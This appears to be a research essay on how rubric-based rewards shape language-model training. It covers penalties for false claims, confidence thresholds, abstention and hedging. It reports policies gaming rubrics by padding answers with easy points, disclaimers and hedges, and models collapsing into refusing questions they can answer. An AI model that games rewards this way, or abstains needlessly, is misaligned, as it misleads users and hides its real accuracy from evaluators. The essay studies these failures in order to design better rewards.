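Suppose a key lists ten statements and gives one point for each true statement a response asserts and one point for each false statement it leaves out. An indiscriminate policy asserts all ten. A selective policy asserts 60% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones. A silent policy asserts nothing.

| Policy | Score with 9 true, 1 false | Score with 5 true, 5 false |
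|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 9 | 5 |
| Selective | 6.2 | 7 |
| Silent | 1 | 5 |

With nine true statements and one false one, the indiscriminate policy wins by almost three points, although it does not distinguish true statements from false ones. With five of each, it does no better than silence, and the selective policy beats both. Penalizing asserted falsehoods, instead of rewarding their omission, would not change the gaps between the policies.

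If a policy asserts a share $H$ of the true statements and a share $F$ of the false ones, its score on the even key is

$$5H + 5(1-F) = 5 + 5(H-F).$$

The over-claiming technique uses the difference $H-F$ as its index of knowledge. An even key therefore ranks policies by how well they separate truths from falsehoods, regardless of how readily they assert things in general.

The key doesn't have to be exactly even to favour this selective policy. Four false statements in ten are enough, since the selective policy then scores 6.8 and the indiscriminate policy scores 6. A policy that is worse at telling true statements from false ones would need a more even key. Too many false statements would penalize a policy for using its knowledge. With two true statements and eight false ones, silence scores 8 and the selective policy only 7.6.

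In theory, a key with few false statements can make up for it by giving each one more weight. If the only false statement in the nine-to-one key were worth nine points, the three policies would score 9, 12.6 and 9. But the whole correction would then depend on whether a response contains one particular falsehood.

### When a doubtful claim pays

In the ten-statement example, the policy considers every statement in the key, but in training, most of what it could say, true or false, isn't in the key.

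Suppose the policy is deciding whether to add a claim that it believes true with probability $p$. If the claim is true, it appears in the key with probability $h$ and earns $a$. If it is false, the key catches it with probability $k$ and charges $c$. The expected change in reward is

$$p\,h\,a - (1-p)\,k\,c,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{kc}{ha + kc}.$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. A policy that maximizes its expected reward adds every claim above the threshold and leaves out every claim below it.

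| Chance that a true claim earns credit, $h$ | Chance that a false claim costs reward, $k$ | Size of penalty relative to credit, $c/a$ | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any above 0 | 0 | Any | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 50% |

If the key never penalizes false claims, adding any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score. Equal credits and penalties set the threshold for asserting a claim at a probability of one half only when the key covers true and false claims equally well. In the third row, the penalty for a false claim equals the credit for a true one, so the key looks balanced, but the policy can still raise its expected score by asserting claims to which it assigns a probability below one half.

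The formula always multiplies penalty weight by coverage, so a key that catches one error in a hundred needs penalties ten times as large as a key that catches one in ten. The number of penalties doesn't appear in the formula, and adding ten false items raises $k$ only if the policy would otherwise make those errors.

Large penalties also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly penalizes one true claim in a hundred. With a penalty of $3a$, a claim that is certainly true loses a tolerable $0.03a$ of its expected gain of $0.3a$. With a penalty of $30a$, it loses the full $0.3a$, so the policy gains nothing by asserting even claims that are certainly true. Better coverage of errors doesn't have this drawback, so it is more useful than a larger penalty.

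The sodium bicarbonate rubric shows how low the confidence threshold can be in practice. The right dose earns 5 points and the wrong one loses at most 1, so naming a dose raises the expected score at any confidence above one in six. If the answer also warns about overcorrection, a wrong dose loses nothing, so naming one raises the expected score at any confidence above zero.

The formula applies only to whether a policy should add a claim. A policy choosing between two rival claims, such as 150 mEq and 780 mEq, already does better with the likelier one under ordinary presence items. The formula also treats $h$ and $k$ as averages, though both vary with the kind of claim. A policy could learn to be careful about doses, which rubrics check, but not about background statistics, which they mostly leave out. If a kind of claim never earns credit but sometimes loses reward, the threshold for adding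 it is 100%. A key that penalizes many errors but credits few true claims would therefore discourage useful additions that the rubric's author didn't think of.

### Exams that charge for wrong answers

Examiners worked out a version of this rule for true-false tests, subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, dates this method to 1920. For questions with $n$ options, the usual deduction is $1/(n-1)$ of a point per error, which *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* calls formula scoring.

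On a question with five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess is right one time in five, so on average it gains 0.2 and loses 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Because an exam marks every answer, $h$ and $k$ are both 1 and the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The correction only removes the average gain from blind guessing. A student who can rule out one option and guesses among the other four is right a quarter of the time, and so still gains on average.

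The review reports that critics have objected to this correction for a century. It assumes that students either know the answer or guess blindly, when most have partial knowledge. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* notes that penalties have made tests more reliable, but argues for an alternative that students find less stressful. Dutch medical schools still use formula scoring. *Retrieval practice and spaced learning* counts unanswered questions separately because students may prefer to leave some blank.

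Partial knowledge matters even more for a policy, whose false claims are rarely random and usually sound plausible because they resemble something true. A penalty that only cancels the gain from blind guessing would still give most of these claims a positive expected score. Deducting a full point per error raises the break-even probability of being correct to 50%, whatever the number of options.

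### Stating the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this reasoning to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores the same as an error, so a guess is never worse and usually better. Of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model uses a rubric to score responses from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score below a "fair" response that contains falsehoods.

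Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$. With $h = k = 1$ and $a = 1$, that penalty gives a threshold of exactly $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. Several national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise had penalties that were announced to test-takers.

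A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), shows that an error penalty of 3 points is equivalent to giving 75% credit for abstaining and none for an error. One scale is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, as with the two ways of scoring faults in a rubric. The paper also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so the safeguard would have lowered their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

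### Rewards with three values

Kalai and colleagues were writing about evaluation, but Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea as a training reward in *TruthRL*, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained two open models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared the results with those from a binary reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions.

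| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward halved the errors relative to the binary one and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, it lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and the error rate from 47.7% to 18.8%. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

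Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If an abstention scores $u$, answering has the higher expected score when $p - (1-p) > u$, so the threshold for $p$ is $(1+u)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behaviour followed the arithmetic fairly well. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 points of errors and only 1.1 points of correct answers. Raising it to 75% removed another 3.6 points of errors, but also 6.1 points of correct answers. About 63% of the answers lost in the second step would have been right, which is roughly what one would expect of answers held with 50% to 75% confidence.

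Wei and colleagues call the neutral reward the best of the three, but they measure success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what the neutral reward maximizes. If each abstention were worth half a point, the +0.5 model would lead, 51.6 to 49.2. The right threshold depends on how bad an error is. *TIAR* (2026) similarly criticizes the neutral reward for fixing the threshold at 50% for every question. It proposes rewarding abstention more when most sampled attempts at a question fail, and penalizing it when most succeed.

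### Penalties that GRPO can't use

The threshold formula describes what a policy should do to maximize its reward. GRPO moves the policy toward that behaviour only if the penalty differs between responses to the same prompt. Like any other criterion, a penalty for a false claim has no effect on the comparison if all 16 responses make the claim or none does.

If each response asserts the falsehood independently with probability $q$, the chance that a group of 16 contains both kinds of response is

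$$1 - q^{16} - (1-q)^{16}.$$

At $q$ = 10% this is 81%, but at both 1% and 99% it is only 15%. A penalty therefore has the least effect on errors the policy almost never makes, which is harmless, and on errors it almost always makes, which is a problem. If a misconception appears in nearly every sample, listing it in the key barely changes anything until some responses leave it out. Penalties on other prompts might make the policy more cautious in general, but that effect is less direct.

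Lack of variation is a common problem with all kinds of rubric rewards. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that only 9% to 20% of the variance in point-based rewards lay between responses to the same prompt, depending on the subject and the number of responses. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when all the responses in a group get the same score, it is usually because every response satisfies every criterion, and rarely because every response fails. Absence items seem especially prone to this, since a response satisfies most of them by not mentioning something.

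Some developers respond by changing the weights. *RuACT* (2026) tests a control method that reweights criteria by how much the responses in a group differ on them. This could give rare errors too little weight, because an error in one response out of 16 produces much less variance than an even split.

GRPO can also make the size of a penalty irrelevant. If the only difference within a group of 16 responses is that one is penalized, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of −3.9 and the others +0.26, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. This explains a failure that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts that stated a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold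 was, and too often when errors carried no penalty.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the division. Most of their groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the size of the stated penalty rarely affected the policy. They kept the subtraction of the mean, dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it did answer rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When they restored the division, the model's behavior no longer changed with the threshold.

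This is less of a problem with rubrics, because other items usually spread the scores out. A 1-point penalty for a false claim may leave a response above its group's average, while a 5-point penalty may push it below. The size of the penalty therefore matters more in rubric training than in training on short answers.

### Penalties hidden by a floor

Many rubrics raise negative totals to zero. Suppose a rubric offers 10 positive points, and four responses get these results:

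| Response | Earned | Charged | Reward without a floor | Reward with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Careless | 4 | 6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Reckless | 4 | 12 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the floor, the careless, reckless and empty responses receive the same score. If a group contained only those three kinds, GRPO would get no learning signal from it. The floor also encourages guessing when a response's total is likely to be below zero, because another false claim doesn't lower the score and enough true ones might bring the total back above zero. In that case, $k$ is effectively zero, however many errors the key lists.

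Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, report a similar effect for rewards on stated confidence. When they replaced part of a well-behaved scoring rule with a constant, the policy's confidence drifted to the edge of the constant region, and its decisions got worse or stayed the same.

To avoid clipping rewards at zero, a key with many penalties should either let rewards go negative or use the formula that credits a response for avoiding faults and never gives a negative reward.

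### Does a penalty make the policy fall silent?

The most serious objection to penalties is that a policy can avoid them all by making no claims. Under the threshold formula, this is the best strategy only when no available claim clears the threshold, so a policy with any useful information should score higher by including it. But the formula describes an ideal learner, and Che and colleagues show that a real one can behave quite differently.

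Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. The model should answer only the easy half, for an average reward of 0.4 over all questions. But if it starts out answering everything, it loses 0.7 points per question on average. Training then makes it less likely to answer any question, easy or hard. As its probability of answering approaches zero, it produces too few answers to learn from the reward which ones were worth giving. The usual safeguard, a term that keeps the policy close to the original model, weakens at the same rate.

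Che and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on factual questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

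This is strong evidence that silence can result, though the researchers created the conditions for it. They chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points, and they made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. TruthRL avoided the problem, probably because its penalty was only 1 point and its questions were easier relative to that penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

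Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple test for when a model risks collapsing into abstention. If a correct answer earns a reward of $r$, an abstention earns $b$, and the model is right with probability $p$, it should keep answering as long as $pr > b$. They checked this on school mathematics, where their model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, and checked a matching rule on logic and programming tasks. No run that started on the safe side of the threshold collapsed. On the mathematics problems, they also found a ratio of $r$ to $b$ low enough that the model almost stopped answering.

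Models that started slightly below the break-even accuracy sometimes recovered, if training improved their accuracy before they stopped making attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward later. In one logic task, three models trained this way kept attempting the honest answer at least 67% of the time, while models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to no more than 47%. A rubric could similarly phase in penalties after the policy has learned to earn the positive points, although none of these studies tried this.

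Another remedy is to penalize needless silence. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that received no penalty for refusing answerable questions refused many more of them, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. Adding a penalty for such refusals restored the accuracy. A rubric already has a similar effect, because an empty response forfeits every presence item. This is a good reason to keep the presence items when adding false items to a key, and it makes silence from balance alone less of a worry. The risk comes from penalties so heavy that the policy's typical response would score worse than an empty one.

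### Hedging

A policy can also respond to penalties by hedging its claims. It might write that a dose of 780 mEq "may be considered", which a judge might credit if the dose is right and overlook if it is wrong.

Suppose a hedged claim earns a share $u$ of the normal credit and risks a share $v$ of the normal penalty. Hedging then pays when

$$p > \frac{v\,kc}{u\,ha + v\,kc}.$$

If the judge gives full credit to hedged truths and ignores hedged falsehoods, both $v$ and the threshold are zero. The policy can then assert anything without penalty by adding "may". If the judge reduces credit and penalty for hedged claims in the same proportion, the threshold is the same as for a plain claim.

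Hedging can be useful if the judge treats it sensibly. Suppose a key has full coverage and equal credits and penalties, and a hedged claim earns half the credit if true and loses a quarter of the penalty if false. A writer then scores best by staying silent below 33% confidence, hedging between 33% and 60%, and asserting plainly above 60%. Most readers would want roughly that from a careful writer. The objection about hedging therefore applies to judges that can't tell "is" from "may be", and a key can help them by stating the credit and penalty for a hedged claim.

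Wu and colleagues tried a more exact form of hedging, in which the model states its confidence as a number. They averaged the penalties for all possible thresholds into one reward, which for stated confidence $s$ is $2s - s^2$ if the answer is right and $-s^2$ if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when $s$ equals the true probability of being right, so the model does worse if it overstates or understates its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a family of such averages has this property. Che and colleagues recommend the same approach as a remedy for abstention, because the model answers every question during training and the developer applies a threshold afterwards.

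### How far short answers are a guide to long ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a single checkable answer, where every correct answer is rewarded and every error is penalized. In a long response, a rubric covers only some of the true claims and usually a much smaller share of the false ones. The threshold in TruthRL was 50% because the grader caught every mistake. With the same +1 and −1, a rubric that credited three-tenths of the true claims and caught a tenth of the false ones would have a threshold of 25%.

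Assigning blame is also harder in a long response than in a short answer. One wrong sentence brings a penalty on the whole response, so training takes many more samples to isolate the sentence responsible. In the meantime, the policy may learn to write less overall.

Long responses ought to be easier in one respect. The collapse that Che and colleagues observed involved an all-or-nothing choice, while a policy writing several paragraphs can drop a doubtful sentence and keep the rest. The policy could still drift toward short, safe answers, since a general habit of brevity learned on hard prompts could carry over to easy ones. But the drift would probably be slower, and developers could see it in the average length and in the scores on presence items.

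Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme fits biographies and other open-ended writing poorly. It would be more natural to consider how many falsehoods a response contains than to count any response with a falsehood as an error. They also call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since errors differ in seriousness and a writer can express doubt by leaving out details or asking a question.

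Wu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to move from whole answers to separate claims. Replacing a doubtful step with "I don't know" would have made the rest of the solution stop making sense, so the model attached a confidence score to each step instead. They had no labels for which steps were correct and had to train on the final answer alone. On their logarithmic measure of how much abstention improves the ratio of right to wrong, one model scored 0.806 for whole answers but only 0.183 for individual claims, and another scored 0.683 and 0.301. The two levels start from different accuracies, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gains shrank considerably even in mathematics, where the final answer gives some indication of whether the steps were right. A medical explanation with one invented statistic may have no such final answer, so the key would have to include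 a check for the statistic itself.

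## What policies learn from keys made mostly of presence items

If a key barely penalizes false claims, a policy should learn to make more claims, including doubtful ones. Experiments on short answers can't show whether this happens in long responses, because their graders caught every error. The most direct evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a model on RubricHub's lopsided rubrics and had judges compare it with the untrained version, both with and without seeing the rubrics.

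### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, sampling 16 responses per prompt with a limit of 2,000 tokens each. The training judge in the main medical run, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria, so grading mistakes should explain little of the result. A weaker training judge did make the outcome worse, however.

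The panel then compared the trained and untrained models on 500 medical prompts. Judges who applied the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who saw only the question and the two responses preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The panel's rubric verdicts were almost unrelated to its overall preferences. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judge models picked a winner both with and without the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 82% of the prompts where the rubric had favoured the trained model, and on 86% of those where it had favoured the untrained one.

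The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column gives the changes for the same trained model on HealthBench's prompts.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
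| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges on the panel scored completeness higher and factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality lower. Conciseness fell more than three times as far as factual correctness, so padding was much of what they marked down. A key that penalized only false assertions would not penalize padding that is true.

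No clinician compared the two models' responses. The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts only on whether a response met a given criterion, not on which of two responses was better. They also instructed the rubric-free judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it partly predetermines the result.

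### Which items improved

The researchers also measured how much of the rubric weight each model satisfied, by type of item.

| What the item checks | Untrained | Trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| Lists certain entities | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Makes a specific assertion | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
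| Has a certain style or format | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| **All presence items** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** |
| Is verifiably correct | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Respects a constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| **All absence items** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** |

The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer regardless of the case. Mentioning a topic came next. Specific assertions, which require knowledge, improved about a third as much as disclaimers did. One would expect this order if the policy learned to earn the easiest points first.

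The results for absence items are more puzzling. Scores on these items declined entirely because of constraints, such as not inventing eligibility criteria. Scores on items for verifying correctness rose slightly, although the rubric-free judges found the responses less accurate, and the same split appeared on HealthBench. Perhaps the correctness items covered points on which the policy had improved. Or perhaps a judge is more lenient when deciding whether an answer "contains no medically incorrect statements" than when rating its accuracy.

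Each change affects the score in proportion to its items' share of the weight. Presence items make up 90.2%, so their improvement added about 13.4 points. Absence items make up 8.6%, so their decline took away only about 0.2 points.

One might conclude that the absence items simply need more weight, but these figures suggest otherwise. If each type carried half the weight, the trained model would still score higher, by

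$$0.5 \times 14.9 - 0.5 \times 2.0 \approx 6.5 \text{ points}.$$

Absence items would need about 88% of the weight before the trained model lost its lead. This figure doesn't predict the result of training on the reweighted key, which would produce a different policy. It does show that RubricHub's absence items barely detected a decline that was obvious to the rubric-free judges. In terms of the confidence threshold, the key detected too few errors, and a larger penalty has no effect on errors that no item detects.

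### More false claims, but perhaps not a larger share

Over the medical run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the numbers of factual claims and incorrect claims both rose. The policy may have become more willing to assert doubtful things, or it may have written more at the same level of accuracy. For example, if a response grows from 20 claims with 2 false to 50 claims with 5 false, the number of errors more than doubles, but the error rate stays at 10%.

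To look into this, Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the claims from responses to 200 prompts at eight points in training and compared them with how well the responses satisfied the rubric. Pooling all the responses would have been misleading. Hard prompts produce both lower rubric scores and more errors, which can hide a tendency for errors to increase as the score on any one prompt improves. The researchers therefore subtracted each prompt's own average,

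$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i,$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement for prompt $i$ at point $t$ in training. What remains is the change on the same prompt as training went on.

| Correlation with | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence items satisfied, RubricHub | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence items satisfied, RubricHub | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
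| Presence items satisfied, HealthBench | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Absence items satisfied, HealthBench | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Responses that satisfied more presence items contained more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false hardly changed. Responses that satisfied more absence items had a slightly lower proportion of false claims. This relationship is weak, but it is in the direction advocates of balanced keys would hope for.

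The near-zero figures weaken the simplest argument against presence items. According to that argument, a policy that loses nothing by guessing should add claims in which it has less and less confidence, so the share of false claims should rise as responses grow. The analysis shows little sign of this, although the researchers describe the error rate on HealthBench prompts as generally "non-decreasing". Presence items may counteract the rise by rewarding correct facts, so that the policy gets better at choosing claims while also making more of them. The analysis is much stronger evidence that the policy writes too much than that it no longer favors true claims over false ones.

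The drop of 0.85 in factual correctness doesn't show whether the share of false claims rose, because the judges' scale counts errors. A medical response with one or two minor false claims gets a 5, one with three or four gets a 3, and one with five or more gets a 1. The response in the example above would fall from 5 to 1 even if its share of errors stayed the same.

A patient may still be worse off with five false claims than with two, whatever else the response says. But the choice of remedy depends on whether accuracy per claim has changed. If it is constant, anything that shortens responses will also remove false claims, and false items have no special advantage. Their advantage would come from changing which claims the policy makes.

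### How well the explanation holds up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of listing every way an answer can be bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false. The policy therefore earns points for adding relevant-looking material, while the key doesn't penalize most of the damage that material does.

The pattern of gains and the change in response length both fit this account. Among responses to the same prompt, satisfying presence items correlated with length at 0.53, while satisfying absence items had essentially no correlation with it. The overall rating also fell less where responses grew less. In the science run with the same training judge, responses became 1.6 times as long instead of 2.8 times, and the rating fell by about 0.3 instead of 1.

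However, correlations within one training run are poor evidence of cause. Any two things that rise steadily during training will correlate, and a longer response will tend to satisfy more presence items regardless of why it is longer. The researchers trained only one model per configuration, so their confidence intervals account for variation across evaluation prompts but not across training runs. Most importantly, they never changed the key's balance. They say they haven't established a mechanism, and they suggest reweighting items and adding targeted negative criteria as next steps.

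The smaller decline on HealthBench seems to me weaker evidence than they suggest. They call it consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so the rubrics' balance can't explain the smaller decline. HealthBench's prompts drew out less of the new behaviour, since responses to them became only 1.7 times as long.

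A better comparison is how often each set of rubrics matched the rubric-free verdicts. HealthBench's did on 58.5% of decided prompts, and RubricHub's on only 27.8%. The rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model 74% of the time when HealthBench's rubrics favoured it, and 49% of the time when they favoured the trained model. For RubricHub, these figures were almost equal, at 86% and 82%. HealthBench's key therefore carried some information about overall quality that RubricHub's lacked. Balance may be one reason, but physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and language models wrote RubricHub's, and that difference could easily matter more.

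### Later training runs

Ryu and colleagues ran the closest replication, using the same base model, RubricHub data and rubric-free judging instructions but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their model trained on the standard coverage reward beat the untrained model on 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of science prompts. The science figure nearly matches the 37.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their stronger training judge.

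On the medical prompts, satisfaction of presence items rose from 20.3% to 35.3%, and satisfaction of absence items fell from 40.4% to 37.2%. Average length rose from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. The factual correctness rating fell from 4.90 to 3.77, and conciseness fell from 5.58 to 1.14, close to the bottom of the scale.

The trained model's answer to a question about whether allergies cause coughing shows how a response can get that long. The model answered the question, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and then added a note, a section of detailed information and further guidance on medication, much of which repeated the same drugs. Most of this was redundant rather than false.

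A failure on a physics problem was closer to the one balanced keys are meant to prevent. The model correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π, then added a check that contradicted this result. It then rejected an assumption in the check and kept its original answer. A presence item for 2π would give full credit with or without the faulty check.

Ryu and colleagues also had a language model raise the weights of RubricHub's existing absence items and trained a policy on the result, though the arithmetic above makes this change look unpromising. The new policy won 8.5% of medical comparisons, up from 3.1%, but its responses were nearly as long, at 9,106 characters. On HealthBench, its win rate was 6.3%, compared with 7.1% for the standard reward. Of the experiments in these studies, this one comes closest to changing only the balance, and the change barely helped. However,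 the experiment tested heavier penalties for what the key already checks, not a key that catches more false claims.

A more independent replication shows that the reversal depends on the domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a different small model, three times in each of four domains. Without seeing a rubric, two judge models then compared the trained model's responses with the untrained model's. Their instructions covered usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and needless length. The table excludes ties and cases where a judge's preference changed with the order of the responses.

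| Domain | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical result persists with a new model, new judges and repeated training, which removes much of the concern about single runs. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Extra material may be less of a problem in a story or an essay than in medical advice, where it can be wrong or bury an urgent instruction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why the two domains differ, and it attributes the medical decline to adding up criteria rather than to the missing penalties.

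The science row is a reason for caution about all rubric-free judging. Two judges compared the same pairs of responses, and one nearly always chose the trained model while the other nearly always chose the untrained one. The three models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with each other in medicine, but a preference from a single model, such as the GPT-5.4 verdicts that Ryu and colleagues rely on, deserves less trust. The judges in this replication also weren't told to assess factual accuracy, so the results don't directly measure false claims.

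In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a similar decline that probably has a different cause. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also had a stronger model grade the responses on other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Both judges applied the same rubrics, so the gap between their scores reflects how they graded rather than what the key left out.

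### An experiment that would isolate balance

To test whether balance itself matters, researchers would have to change the direction of some items and hold everything else fixed. They could take one set of prompts, each with a RubricHub rubric, and train two groups of policies with the same base model, judge and additive formula. They would add ten presence items to each rubric for one group, and ten false items with the same total weight for the other. The false items would come from errors the model actually makes on those prompts. Each group would need several training runs.

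The extra presence items matter because adding any ten items changes the reward, and the benefit of a longer rubric could otherwise be mistaken for the benefit of balance. The items that penalize false claims must come from the model's own errors, because a penalty for a claim that no response makes has no effect. The researchers would also have to check that the judge applied both kinds of item about equally well.

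A third group could use the original rubric with a length penalty, set so that its responses were about as long as those from the group with false items. This control is needed because length could explain a drop in errors, though it may not explain everything that judges dislike. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the response limit shortened medical answers by 42% but hardly changed how well they met physician-written criteria.

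The main outcomes would be the number and share of false claims, including claims that no item in the key mentions, and coverage of the true ones. Experts who hadn't seen the rubrics should also compare the responses. If the policies trained on false items made a smaller share of false claims than both other groups, more criteria or shorter answers alone would not explain the improvement. If they merely avoided the listed falsehoods, they would have learned only a list of errors. If they did no better than the group with the length penalty, developers could get the same benefit without writing false items.

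## The view that adding up criteria is the fault

A different kind of experiment keeps the criteria fixed and changes how the reward combines them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a series of these experiments and concludes that the weighted sum does more to make trained policies worse than anything missing from the key. If that is right, adding false items to a rubric would help little, because a policy could make up the lost points on easy criteria.

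### How easy points make up for a missed decision

One RubricHub prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, mentioning whiplash or muscle strain earns 7, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the person has already said, earns 8. An answer that leaves out the warning signs can therefore make up for the lost 10 points by mentioning whiplash and repeating that the pain followed the accident, which together earn 15.

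The researchers call this compensation, and it also weakens penalties. The same rubric gives 9 points for not claiming that a single diagnosis is certain, and an answer that does claim this can recover those points in the same way. When points are added up, enough extra material can offset any deduction.

Each criterion is also worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to satisfy. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding someone to drink water takes almost none, yet both may be worth the same number of points.

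Still, compensation alone gives a policy no reason to get the hard part wrong, since an answer that covers both the warning signs and the whiplash scores higher than one that covers only the whiplash. Easy points do harm when collecting them obscures the decision, for example by burying an instruction to call an ambulance under pages of background. Neither a sum nor any other way of combining the criteria would penalize that unless a criterion mentions it or the judge objects unprompted.

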